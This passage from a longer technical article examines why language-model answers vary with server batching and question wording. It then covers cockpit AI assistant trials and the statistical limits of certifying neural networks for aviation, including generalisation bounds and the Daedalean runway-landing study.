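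The answers varied because the server processed requests together in batches of different sizes. The GPU's routines divide the work among the cores differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment. A server that received exactly the same set of requests again would repeat its answers, but a user cannot see or control the other requests.

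The researchers asked a large model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 responses continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

Queens is part of New York City, so both versions are correct, but the split shows why rounding matters more for a language model than for the classifier. A rounding difference can change the classifier's label for one track without affecting the next, whereas a changed token in a language model becomes part of the input for the rest of the answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes the same effect in models that reason at length before answering, where a small early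 difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning and sometimes a different result.

Thinking Machines Lab then replaced the GPU routines with versions that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, a server took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version and 42 seconds with an improved one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34 per cent for a similar mode in SGLang, a program for running language models on servers. That mode also accepts a seed with each request, so answers can be repeatable at temperatures above zero.

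### Repeatable servers in 2026

Factors other than batch size can also change a model's output. Qin and colleagues tested the repeatable modes of SGLang and vLLM, another widely used program, by comparing the scores for the next token bit by bit. They varied the batch, whether the server processed a prompt in one piece or several, and whether it reused stored results from an earlier request. Three of the four configurations they tried matched every time with one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, but all four produced mismatches in every kind of test with another, Gemma 3 4B. vLLM's repeatable mode never matched in 90 comparisons when the prompt was split differently.

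Qin and colleagues therefore wrote their own program and proved, with software that checks each step, that such scheduling decisions cannot change its output. The proof assumes that some unverified parts, such as the compiler for the GPU code, work correctly. In 5,488 comparisons on seven models, the program had no mismatches. It was faster than vLLM's repeatable modes when most of the work was generating text, but slower than SGLang's and than the ordinary versions of vLLM and SGLang.

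Most of the other work of 2026 is about making repeatable output faster. *CoRun* (2026) reports that routines that ignore the batch size can cut the number of requests a server handles by up to 74 per cent. Its own method keeps the faster routines and pads each batch to a fixed shape. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes only the few settings through which the batch affects the choice of routine. This version took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the ordinary software, while the existing repeatable modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. *Detent* also reports that when only the load on the ordinary software varied, the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems (2.5 per cent) changed.

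These drawbacks mainly affect servers with many users. An assistant with its own processor in a fighter can handle one question at a time, which keeps its batch size constant. The developer would still have to make the software split long prompts and reuse stored results the same way every time.

Fixing the seed does not replace this work. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) examined token probabilities across several GPUs, batch sizes and models. It found that changes in running conditions had little effect on probabilities near 0 or 1 but a significant effect on those between 0.2 and 0.8. In the example above, "Track" has a probability of 0.6652 at temperature 1. If the random-number generator produces 0.6650, the software picks "Track". If rounding lowers the probability of "Track" to 0.6649, the software picks "The" with the same seed.

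### The same question in other words

Even if the developer fixes all of this and the assistant answers "Which track is closest?" in exactly the same way a thousand times, it may name the wrong track every time. Qin and colleagues point out that their definition does not cover correctness, and that a system can satisfy it while producing wrong tokens. A perfectly repeatable model can also give a different answer if the pilot asks "Who's nearest to me?" on the next flight, because the new wording is a different input to the network.

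Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, measured how often this happens. They took factual and mathematical questions from four standard tests, had a language model reword them, and discarded rewordings that automatic checks judged to have changed the meaning. Human reviewers looked at about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and agreed with the checks in 92 to 98 per cent of cases. The researchers then gave all the versions to 13 models, using deterministic decoding to keep chance out of the results.

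Average accuracy usually fell by less than five percentage points, but many individual verdicts changed, in both directions. For up to 23 per cent of the questions, depending on the model and test, the verdict on the original wording differed from the verdict on most of the rewordings. Up to 47 per cent of the sets of rewordings contained conflicting results. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) also found inconsistency when multiple-choice questions were put in six wordings each. On average, models gave more than one answer to 15 to 30 per cent of the questions.

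*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same group, compared the effect of rewording a question with the effect of chance. Four models answered about 400 questions in seven wordings, five times per wording, at temperature 0.7. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, two answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than two answers to the same wording. In the exception, the model got only about 1 per cent of the questions right, which left little room for its answers to differ. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) made the same comparison for models that look at images of a robot at work and rate its progress on an instruction.

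| Models and setting | Same wording repeated | Different wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B on questions that invite common misconceptions, temperature 0.7 | 6.6% of pairs disagree | 17.2% of pairs disagree |
| Greedy decoding, range across models and tests | 0.2–4.9% disagree | Up to 16.4% disagree |
| Models that rate a robot's progress, spread of ratings (standard deviation) | 0.09 | 0.52 |

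The first column contains sampling randomness and numerical variation, which the developer can remove. The second column contains mostly unpredictable generalisation. An untested wording, like the new type of drone, is an input absent from the test data.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) appears to contradict these results, but it measured how similar answers were in meaning, and such a measure can miss errors that matter in a cockpit. It had 42 models answer 30 open-ended requests and their rewordings, and rewording lowered the similarity score by only 0.04. A similarity measure would probably score "Track 14, twenty-two miles" and "Track 41, twenty-two miles" as nearly identical.

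The rewording experiments also have limits, because they used general knowledge and mathematics questions and many of the models were small or a year or two old. The best models of late 2026 may therefore do better, but a model that has to run on a fighter's own processor would probably be small. In the later study by Faghih and colleagues, letting a model reason before it answered did not solve the problem. On a general knowledge test, it lowered the Qwen-3 models' accuracy by 3 points on average and the share of questions they answered correctly in every wording by 10.9 points.

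That last measure is closer to what a pilot needs than accuracy. Let A be the share of a question's wordings that a model answers correctly. If the pilot picks a wording at random on each of five flights, the chance that all five answers are right is A⁵, and the chance that at least one is right is 1 − (1 − A)⁵. Suppose two assistants both have an average A of 0.5. The first answers half of the questions correctly under every wording and the other half under none, so all five answers are right for 50 per cent of the questions. The second has A = 0.5 on every question, so the chance that all five are right is 0.5⁵, or about 3 per cent.

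Real models differ in this way, though less dramatically. Faghih and colleagues compared 118 pairs of models with nearly equal average scores. In about half of the pairs, one model more often got all five wordings right, while the other more often got at least one right. A developer who chooses a model by its average score may therefore pick the less dependable one.

### Controls on what the assistant can say

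Greedy decoding removes the random draw and requires no extra computation. It also lets developers apply the margin test for classifiers to each token, but a 50-token answer has 50 points at which the top two scores could be nearly tied. A developer who wants sampling can record the seed instead, though this preserves only one of many possible draws. Both measures make faults reproducible on the ground, which investigators need, but neither reduces the share of wrong answers by much.

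Restricting the output does more. The developer could write 40 messages, such as "Closest hostile track: [number], [distance] miles", and have reviewers approve each one. The language model would only select one, and conventional software would fill in the number and distance from the radar's track list. The assistant could then never report a track that isn't on the list or phrase a warning ambiguously.

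The language model in this design is a second classifier, which sorts questions into 40 classes, and the developer can test it as one. It can still select the wrong message. If the pilot asks for the closest track of any kind and the model selects the message about hostile ones, the reply will be fluent and true but won't answer his question. Including the interpretation in the message, as the word "hostile" does here, gives him a chance to notice. The drawback is that the assistant cannot answer anything outside its 40 messages, and much of the appeal of a language model is that it can answer questions nobody planned for.

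A looser arrangement lets the model write freely but checks the result before anyone uses it. Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026) propose this for regulated software development in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*. Engineers first decide which properties of a result matter to the next step, and two results count as equivalent if they agree in those properties. Before the model runs, the engineers also define a fixed check that accepts or rejects each result.

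For the closest-track question, the properties would be the track number and the distance, which conventional code could compare with the track list in flight. The proposal is a design with no experiment of its own. It works only where something can check the answer, and nobody can write such a check for "What is that aircraft likely to do next?"

Checking the output also does not always make a system repeatable. In an experiment by Dhage, cited by Mandl and colleagues, models carried out regulated tasks with software tools. Limiting the possible steps, dictating the choice of tool and validating the output had mixed effects on repeatability. Most configurations became fully repeatable only when the software also checked the model's plan against a fixed format before any tool ran.

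Retrieval is the usual control when the answers are in documents. The software searches approved text for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) describes an adviser built at Stanford University that searches aircraft manuals, emergency procedures and FAA documents. A pilot or an investigator can look up the passage behind an answer, which restores some traceability. But the model may misread the passage, and rewording the question may lead the search to a different one. Showing only the approved passage, word for word, prevents the first problem but not the second.

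The most conservative option is to give the model only functions with no safety effect, which puts it at level E, where DO-178C sets no objectives. The developer would still have to show that the model cannot disturb other software and that a wrong answer has no safety effect. Finding a page in the maintenance records after landing might qualify, but telling a fighter pilot which track is closest would not, because he may turn towards or away from it based on the answer.

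### The case for tolerating some randomness

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues against forcing language models to be deterministic and for judging the whole distribution of their outputs. This has a precedent in aviation, where authorities accept random hardware failures as long as dangerous ones are rare enough. For catastrophic failures of large airliners, the usual limit is about one in a billion flight hours. The same reasoning might apply to an assistant if its random errors were also rare and the pilot or another system caught most of them.

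The argument is strongest for the random draw, because the software computes the probability of every token. If 99.9 per cent of the probability for a question lies on answers that name the right track, sampling will name a wrong one about once in a thousand attempts. Greedy decoding would probably avoid that error, so a developer needs a reason to keep the draw. One reason is that comparing several sampled answers can reveal uncertainty. If five sampled answers name five different tracks, the software can show "no answer", whereas greedy decoding would give one track with no sign of that uncertainty.

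Rewording the question can serve the same purpose. Faghih and colleagues found in their first study that when a model rewords a question and answers several versions, it recovers some of the correct answers it would otherwise miss. These methods can still be repeatable. With recorded seeds, a procedure that draws five answers and compares them gives the same result on every replay.

The comparison with hardware is much weaker for errors caused by the wording. A phrase that makes the model name the wrong track affects the whole fleet, as a wrong weight in the classifier would. It is a design fault, and engineers working to DO-178C do not assign failure rates to software because software faults are of this kind.

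A distribution measured on one set of questions may also not hold for another. In the later study by Faghih and colleagues, all five answers were correct less often when each responded to a different wording of a question than when all five responded to the same wording. The difference was 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points. A developer who repeated each test question five times and treated the spread as the assistant's error rate would overestimate how well it serves pilots who choose their own words.

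### Language models in real cockpits

Several companies and air forces tried AI assistants in aircraft in 2025 and 2026, although it is often unclear from public accounts whether a language model was involved. The assistant most like the example was Starsage, an "air battle manager" from Raft AI, which pilots of American F-16, F/A-18 and F-35 fighters talked to in an August 2025 trial. According to Fox News' *Fighter pilots take directions from AI in Pentagon's groundbreaking test*, pilots asked it to describe the threats around them, and it reported a single group of five enemy aircraft.

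The sensor feed behind that answer was simulated. A human battle manager monitored each scenario, and pilots could ask to speak to a person. Raft AI's chief executive claimed that decisions that had taken minutes now took seconds. Semafor's *US fighter pilots try taking directions from AI for the first time* (2025) cautioned that this speed risks removing strategic judgement from the process.

In most other trials, the system has only provided information and advice. LeRAAT, which uses a language model, ran with a flight simulator. Two of its developers, Marc Schlichting and Mykel Kochenderfer, also worked on an iPad assistant that searches manuals and emergency procedures, which the US Air Force Test Pilot School tried in the air. FlightGlobal's *US Air Force partners with Stanford University to test cockpit AI* reported that 24 student test pilots flew a Learjet 25 through test scenarios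 with and without the assistant, while the researchers kept the most dangerous scenarios for the simulator. The researchers were still analysing the results at the time. Comparing flights with and without the assistant could show whether it helps crews, which repeated runs on a computer cannot.

Anews' *US Air Force tests AI-powered pilot assistant aboard military aircraft* (2026) covers a trial on ordinary operational aircraft. The start-up Beacon AI announced in October 2026 that its assistant, Murdock, had completed five flights and 20 hours on three KC-46A tankers. Murdock reads avionics data but does not modify flight-critical systems or control the aircraft. The announcement gives no error rates.

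On the civil side, the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial was among the ten finalists in a competition that EASA held in September 2026. AVweb reported that its cockpit system helps crews to organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. The company stresses that "The pilot remains the decision-maker". That limits what the software can do by itself, but a wrong answer could still cause harm if the pilot acts on it. EASA's current proposal leaves out generative models, so a European applicant could not yet rely on the proposal for an assistant like the one in the example.

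Merlin Labs has connected speech to the flight controls of a Cessna Caravan with an experimental label. Its system uses a language-processing model to interpret instructions from a mock air traffic controller and replies by radio in a synthetic voice. CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes* describes a flight in which the aircraft began turning to a new course after the test pilot said "Authorize". A controller's instruction reduces to a few values, such as a heading or an altitude, which the pilot can compare with what he heard on the radio. An emergency is harder to reduce to a few values. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tests language models on aircraft emergency procedures in a software cockpit, where a model has to carry out the steps of a procedure instead of only describing them.

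## What testing can show about inputs the network has not seen

In service, a network can receive inputs that its developers never tested, such as a reworded question or a radar return from a new type of drone. Generalisation is a network's ability to give good outputs on inputs not used in its development. The generalisation gap is the difference between its error rate on the developers' data and its error rate in service.

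Repeatability does not show how a network will perform on inputs it has not seen. A program that stored 10,000 training tracks with their labels and answered "airliner" to anything else would be perfectly repeatable and make no mistakes on the stored tracks, but it would be useless in the air. Engineers call milder forms of this problem overfitting. They look for it by keeping some data out of training and comparing the errors on that data with the errors on the training data.

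A network can also pass a properly run test and then perform worse in service, because its error rate depends on the mix of inputs it receives. Suppose the cockpit classifier labels every turboprop airliner "helicopter" and every other airliner correctly. If turboprops make up one in 200 of the airliner tracks in the test data, the classifier scores 99.5 per cent and meets its requirement of 99 per cent. If the squadron then moves to a region where one airliner in ten is a turboprop, the score falls to 90 per cent.

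### Gaps, drift and sensitivity

Surprises in service have at least three causes, which need different remedies. One is that the developers' data do not cover the whole operational design domain. The stated domain for the classifier might include helicopters over the sea in rain, although the developers only recorded helicopters over land in dry weather. Recording the missing conditions would fix this.

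Another cause is drift, when the aircraft meets conditions outside the domain, such as a new type of drone or a change in the scale of the echo strengths after a radar update. More recordings of the old conditions would not help. Somebody has to notice the change, and the developer then has to extend the domain or restrict the use of the classifier.

The remaining cause is sensitivity to small changes of input. A track can lie well inside the domain and very close to a recorded track, and still get a different label because its speed differs by less than the radar's measurement error. An adversarial input is a deliberately constructed case of this kind. In *DEM*, Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024) measure this sensitivity as the probability that a random input within a chosen distance ε of a given input receives the same label. A score of 1 means that random changes within that distance practically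 never alter the label.

### How many trials a failure rate needs

Suppose that the classifier fails on each trial with probability p, and that the trials are independent, so that the result of one tells nothing about the next. The chance that it passes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineer wants to know how many clean trials would make a failure rate of p implausible, and picks a small number d, such as 0.01, as the largest acceptable chance of being fooled:

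(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ d

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

n ≥ ln(1/d) / (−ln(1 − p)) ≈ ln(1/d) / p

The approximation holds because −ln(1 − p) is almost equal to p when p is small. At 99 per cent confidence, d is 0.01 and ln(1/d) is about 4.6. To exclude a failure rate of one in a thousand, the engineer therefore needs about 4,600 trials without a failure.

The 99 per cent confidence level means that a classifier with a failure rate of one in a thousand or worse would pass such a test at most once in a hundred attempts. It is not the probability that the classifier is safe. If one failure occurs, the engineer needs about 6,600 trials in all to support the same claim.

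A test that allows no errors is also much harder to pass than the requirement is to meet. To show that the classifier labels 99 airliner tracks in 100 correctly, the engineer needs 459 tracks without an error. A classifier that is right 99.5 per cent of the time meets the requirement but has only a 10 per cent chance of labelling all 459 correctly. Developers who want a good classifier to pass therefore plan a longer test and allow some errors.

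Aviation safety assessments usually state failure limits per flight hour. The table applies the formula to the limits that engineers commonly use for large airliners and treats each hour as one trial.

| Class of hazard | Usual limit per flight hour | Hours without a failure, at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 |
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 460,000 |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 46 million |
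| Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion |

One aircraft flying day and night would need about 525,000 years to collect 4.6 billion hours. A thousand aircraft would need 525 years, and any change to the network during that time would restart the count.

The limits apply to how often a dangerous outcome occurs for the aircraft, and such an outcome may require more than one thing to go wrong. If the pilot catches 99 of every 100 wrong labels, the classifier is allowed to be wrong a hundred times as often as the limit. But the engineers then have to show that the pilot catches that many, including in situations where the classifier tends to be wrong.

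### Butler and Finelli's argument

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli concluded that no practical amount of testing can establish the failure rates that aviation demands of its most critical functions. They were writing about conventional software.

Butler and Finelli considered alternatives such as reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as programmers fix faults. They found that these models also need impractically long tests when the target failure rate is so low.

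Redundancy reduces the testing needed only if the programs' failures can be assumed independent. Tests can just about show that a program fails no more than once in 100,000 hours. If two programs from separate teams each fail at that rate, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But separate teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, and showing that two programs almost never fail together takes as much testing as showing that a single program almost never fails.

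This applies to neural networks, because developers often train several networks from different random starting weights and combine their outputs. The networks all learn from the same data, so if the data contain no helicopters over the sea, none has been trained on that case.

Nobody has 4.6 billion independent recordings of real radar tracks, although computers have become much faster since 1993 and a small classifier could process that many in a reasonable time. A simulator can generate the tracks, but the test then shows how the classifier handles simulated tracks. If the simulator's programmers did not think to include rain over the sea, the test will not cover it.

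### What a generalisation bound states

Many requirements allow far more errors than one in a billion, and for these a test can be very informative. Statisticians describe how informative with a generalisation bound, which has the form "with probability at least 1 − δ, the error in service differs from the measured error by less than ε". The probability refers to the data, so there is a chance of at most δ that the developers happened to collect a misleading sample.

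For one finished network and n independent test tracks, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality gives

ε = √( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

With a million test tracks and δ = 0.01, ε is 0.0016. If the classifier mislabels 0.5 per cent of the test tracks, its error rate in service is below 0.66 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence. This bound does not depend on the size of the network, and calculating it does not require understanding the weights.

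The calculation changes if the developers want to use the training data instead of a separate test set. Training searches through a huge number of possible networks for one that does well on exactly these data, so a good score is partly a result of the search. The bound then has to hold for every network that training could have picked. If there are M of these, the formula becomes

ε = √( ln(2M/δ) / 2n )

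An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights. At 32 bits each, there are 2⁴¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, and with a million training examples ε is about 0.38. Under this bound, a network with no errors on its training data might still be wrong about 38 per cent of the time in service. For a network with a million weights and the same number of examples, ε is 3.3. Engineers call such a bound vacuous, meaning that it gives no information, because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

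Some tighter bounds use other properties of the trained network, such as how far it can be compressed, but they still guarantee much less than large networks achieve in practice. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, cite one for a standard collection of photographs that guarantees an accuracy of just over 5 per cent, when the measured accuracy was 65 per cent. They therefore recommend taking performance figures from separate evaluation data and using bounds based on the network's properties to help detect an overly complex network.

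Both kinds assume that the data come from the same mix of conditions as the flights. This assumption is false in the turboprop example, however large n is.

### From the CoDANN reports to a runway in Florida

EASA and Daedalean, van Dijk's company, worked out how to use such bounds in two joint projects called Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks, or CoDANN. The report on the first, which EASA published in March 2020, proposed the W-shaped process and used a camera system that guides an aircraft to a runway as its example. The second project ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used a system that spots other aircraft in camera images. In *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) hold that any guarantee on unseen data requires checking that inputs in operation fit the expected distribution.

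The two reports mainly develop a method, which Balduzzi and colleagues then applied to a working landing system in a year-long project with the FAA. They worked for Daedalean, which was developing the system, but FAA staff watched the flight tests and the study reports its failures openly.

The system's camera, mounted under the wing, takes six pictures a second. One network finds the runway in each picture. Another takes a crop of 128 by 128 pixels and estimates six numbers that describe the runway's shape in the image, such as the position of the vanishing point, where the runway's edges would meet if extended. Conventional software converts these numbers into the aircraft's position and smooths the result over time.

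The developers collected over 200,000 real images at 14 airports in Europe and the United States, and a trained person took about 20 seconds to mark the runway in each. They added 30,000 synthetic images. They used about 85 per cent of the combined set for training, and expanded that portion to about 100 million samples by rotating and cropping the images and changing their brightness.

The researchers kept several groups of about 2,000 images out of training. One was a random selection of frames, which could be a fraction of a second away from a training frame. Others contained complete landings, and one contained runways that never appeared in training. The table shows the errors in the vertical position of the vanishing point partway through training. The last column gives the share of errors within the network's own estimate of one standard deviation. That share should be about 68 per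 cent.

| Images kept out of training | Median error, pixels | Error exceeded in 1 image in 20 | Within the network's own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random frames | 1.6 | 16.8 | 73% |
| Landings at Buochs, Switzerland | 1.0 | 15.9 | 81% |
| Landings at Brno, Czech Republic | 6.2 | 52.8 | 23% |
| Runways absent from training | 16.8 | 292.4 | 23% |

The median error was about ten times as large on runways the network had not seen as on random frames. Testing only on random frames would not have revealed this. The network also underestimated its errors on the new runways, and the smoothing software relies on those estimates. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the network had memorised some aspects of the runways in its training data and needed data from more runways.

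The runway-detection system flew on a Cessna 182 in Florida on 31 March 2021. At one runway outside its training data, it worked on two of four approaches. On the other two, it detected several runways, including a parallel one, could not identify the right one, and gave no guidance. At another runway outside the training data, it worked on every approach despite sun glare, though incorrect runway data made it slightly underestimate the distance. It briefly tracked a river with two bridges as if it were a runway. In the evening, the FAA's pilots could see the runway when the system could not detect it. By the final landing, the light was below the system's stated limits, and the system did not engage.

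The team investigated the failures involving the river, the parallel runway and the dusk one by one. A flight test like this is a good way to find problems, but with so few approaches it provides little evidence about failure rates.

### A million images that nobody collected

The study also calculated a generalisation bound, but the calculation relied on assumed test results. Balduzzi and colleagues did not collect a final test set, because the system was still under development and collecting one would have been expensive. They used the validation images instead and assumed, for the sake of the example, that a million test images had given the same results. Collecting that many would take 46 hours of flight with a runway in view, and marking them would occupy 20 people for about six weeks.

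They considered the error of each of the six outputs divided by the network's own estimate of its standard deviation. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ, the measured average differs from the true one by at most

ε = √2 · σ · erf⁻¹(1 − δ) / √n

with probability 1 − δ, where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function, a standard function in statistics. They assumed cautiously that σ is below 5 and chose δ so that all their bounds together would fail with a probability of at most one in ten million. With n = 1,000,000, ε is 0.029. For the horizontal position of the vanishing point, the average measured error was 0.284, so the true average lies between 0.255 and 0.313.

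"One in ten million" is the chance of having drawn a misleading set of images, although it resembles a failure rate for a hazardous condition. The landing system could fail on every tenth approach and the bound could still be correct. The bound also covers the average and the spread of the errors, while an accident would come from a rare, very large error. The measured errors followed the normal distribution well in the middle and deviated from it mostly at the extremes, where the bound is least informative.

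The team also removed one runway from the calculation because its errors were clearly biased. They disclose this and say the likely reason is a lack of training data. Because the bound leaves out the worst runway, it does not cover an unknown runway that might behave the same way. The actual validation sets together held about 12,000 images, including synthetic ones. For that many images, the same formula gives a margin of 0.26, nearly as large as the biggest average error, instead of 0.029.

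### Why frames from one flight are not independent trials

Every formula so far applies only to independent trials, but consecutive camera frames are nearly identical, so they are not independent. If the network misjudges the runway because of a shadow, it will probably do so again a sixth of a second later.

Balduzzi and colleagues measured how long errors persist by adding up the correlations between the error in one frame and the errors in later frames. For the outputs they list, frames had to be 2.7 to 3.5 seconds apart to count as uncorrelated. At six frames a second, about 18 consecutive frames are equivalent to one independent trial. A 90-second landing approach therefore gives 540 frames but only about 30 independent ones, and a million frames give only about 55,000. The margin of 0.029 then grows to about 0.12.

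Even this is optimistic, because the calculation subtracts the average error of each approach before measuring correlation, and so leaves out any error that lasts for the whole approach. Large errors on an unfamiliar runway may well be of that kind. When testing whether the system will work at a new airport, each airport counts as one trial, and the study had 14. Even if those 14 were a random selection of airports and the system had worked perfectly at all of them, that would only rule out, at 99 per cent confidence, failure at more than about 28 per cent of airports.

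The developers of the radar classifier could make the same mistake. A radar may update a track every second, so ten minutes behind one airliner yields 600 recordings of the same aircraft, in the same weather, through the same radar. For most purposes, these count as one trial. A claim of "two million test tracks" therefore means little unless the developer also states how many aircraft, days and places the tracks came from.

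### Stating where the network may work

The control on which all others depend is a precise operational design domain. The landing system's limits show what one looks like in practice:

- a distance to the runway of 0.3 to 2 nautical miles
- a height of 100 to 2,300 feet above the ground
- the sun more than 5 degrees above the horizon
- visibility of at least 4 kilometres
- a hard, marked runway that is in the onboard database

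The developers also set limits for the brightness, contrast and sharpness of the image, which software can check in flight. Other conditions are harder to express as a range, such as a tree that hides a corner of the runway or a river that looks like a runway, so developers add detectors for unfamiliar inputs.

Each limit on the conditions in which a network may be used makes the evidence easier to collect but the product less useful. A classifier that may be used only above 10,000 feet, in clear air and against six known types of aircraft might be easy to test, but a fighter pilot would rarely be allowed to rely on it.

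### Measuring what the data cover

Once the domain has numerical limits, developers can check how much of it their data cover. Balduzzi and colleagues divided each of three position parameters into ten intervals, making 1,000 boxes, about 700 of which contained at least one image. Most of the empty boxes represented dangerous positions that test pilots avoid, such as a steep approach from far off to one side. The data also lacked runways wider than 50 metres and desert surroundings, and included too few images from bad weather.

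A weakness of this measure is that the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of parameters. The landing system has six parameters for position and attitude, so ten intervals for each would give a million boxes, of which 200,000 images could fill at most a fifth. A box also counts as covered even if it holds only one image. As with structural coverage in DO-178C, the measure is useful for finding gaps, but covering a box proves little.

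EASA distinguishes completeness, which requires the data to cover the whole domain, from representativeness, which also requires the data to have the same mix of conditions as real operations. The two can conflict. Suppose one track in 10,000 is a fast helicopter low over the sea, and the classifier mislabels every one. A representative test of 4,600 tracks has a 63 per cent chance of including no such helicopter. The classifier may therefore pass, and that result would be correct because its overall failure rate is well below one in a thousand, even though it would still give pilots the wrong label for every such helicopter.

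In *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) address this by setting separate requirements for particular situations. For a network that detects other aircraft in camera images, they would accept worse performance in rare and less dangerous conditions, but would expect the developer to show good performance when the other aircraft is very close. The developer of the classifier could likewise set a separate error limit for missiles and test the classifier on missile tracks alone, however rare these are in service. The overall error rate and the error rate for each dangerous situation then need separate tests.

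The Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) was EASA's largest study of these questions. Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried it out over two years with EU money and finished in May 2024. They looked for practical ways to meet EASA's learning assurance objectives on representative data, generalisation and robustness. According to EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, the planned results included a selection grid to help developers choose methods for checking data. The team tried promising methods on toy problems before moving to complex aviation applications.

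EASA's slides on the project report that developers often do not address the completeness and representativeness of their data at all, and that there is a notable lack of tools for doing so. EASA also calls the balance between representativeness and diversity delicate. An applicant in 2024 could therefore know what EASA wanted under its data objectives but have no standard tool for demonstrating it.

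### Keeping the test honest

The difference between random frames and unknown runways shows why it matters how developers split their data. Gariel and colleagues would require the certification data to come from at least separate flights, and would prefer that an independent party collect them. They also want every version of each dataset recorded, so that an inspector can verify that no certification image was used in training.

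Daedalean's written procedure was similar. Under this procedure, the team marks some recordings as test data right after a flight and leaves them unlabelled until the final check, so that nobody is tempted to use them earlier. Each dataset carries a digital fingerprint and a record of its source data. People other than the annotators inspect a sample of the labels, and may accept or reject the batch but not correct it.

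A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse. If the developers test 20 finished networks and keep the best, M in the earlier formula is 20, and the margin for a million tracks grows only from 0.0016 to 0.0020, as long as they fixed the 20 candidates beforehand. If they study the errors, retrain the network to remove them and test again on the same tracks, the new network has in effect learned from the test, so the formula no longer applies and they need new data. Cima and colleagues also warn that repeated evaluations on the test set can invalidate the guarantees.

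### Setting limits on sensitivity

Coverage and independent test sets do not measure sensitivity, because a label can flip between two neighbouring tracks in the same well-covered box. The developer therefore needs a separate limit on sensitivity, such as "for 999 in 1,000 recorded tracks, no change within the radar's measurement error alters the label". Proofs of local robustness can show that a small network meets this limit. For larger networks, the developer has to test a random sample of changes instead.

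By the same arithmetic, a few thousand random changes around one track can exclude a flip rate of one in a thousand, but excluding one in a billion would take billions. These trials are easy to run and truly independent, because a computer draws them. But they only show what happens under the kind of random change the engineer chose. A search designed to find bad inputs can succeed where random sampling finds nothing, which matters for a fighter because its opponents may try to manipulate its radar picture.

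Katz, Levy and colleagues point out that robustness can differ greatly between output labels, so a single figure for the whole classifier may obscure low robustness on one label. Their method samples changes around each input during operation and flags the output for a human expert if too few of the results agree.

A sensible limit also depends on how the output is used. Balduzzi and colleagues calculated how an error in each of the six image numbers would change the estimated position. Close to the runway and aligned with it, such errors had very little effect on the estimated distance and height. Far away and high up, a small error in one angle could shift the estimated height considerably. Developers can use such a calculation to work back from the largest tolerable error in height to the largest tolerable error in the network's output.

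### Can statistics stand beside DO-178C?

DO-178C does not assign software a failure rate, so engineers cannot conclude that a level A program fails only once in a billion hours. Their safety assessment uses failure rates for hardware and assurance levels for software. A neural network fits this division badly. Its code can follow DO-178C, but reviewers cannot tell what the network will do by reading its weights, and the best evidence about the weights is a measured error rate.

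Opponents of statistical evidence have a strong case. Software faults are design faults, so a measured failure rate depends on how often the operating environment supplies the inputs that trigger them, as with the turboprops. Butler and Finelli also argue that nobody can measure the rate for the most critical functions. Opponents therefore hold that a figure such as "99.9 per cent correct" gives a false impression of precision, and that only a disciplined process keeps the faults out.

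Butler and Finelli's argument is also a problem for those who defend certifying software by its development process. If no test can show a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours, no test has shown that a DO-178C process achieves that rate. Confidence in the process comes from the service record of certified software and from reviewers' ability to check each step. Reviewers lose much of that ability with a trained network, so the process evidence is worth less than it is for ordinary code.

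Supporters of statistical methods often compare a network to a sensor. Certification has always accepted sensors that are sometimes wrong, provided that the manufacturer knows how often and by how much. Balduzzi and colleagues pass their network's estimated errors on to conventional software, as they would with noise from an instrument. Gariel and colleagues distinguish more carefully between the two. Engineers can analyse a radar from the physics upwards because they understand each step between the echo and the detection. For a network that processes camera images, they can only train a complex model and then analyse its performance statistically. Engineers can therefore handle a network's errors as they handle a sensor's, but they cannot predict them nearly as well.

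Katz, Levy and colleagues argue that engineers must show that the failure probability of a system with a neural network stays under the limit from the safety assessment. They hope that their method can one day satisfy level A, but acknowledge that too few techniques are both precise and scalable enough. The test arithmetic makes level A look out of reach for any method that relies on sampled data alone. In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (2024), Agogino, Brat and colleagues at NASA list the kinds of evidence that a certification authority would need, including data coverage, measured performance and formal analysis. They deliberately do not specify how much evidence would be enough for a given level of criticality.

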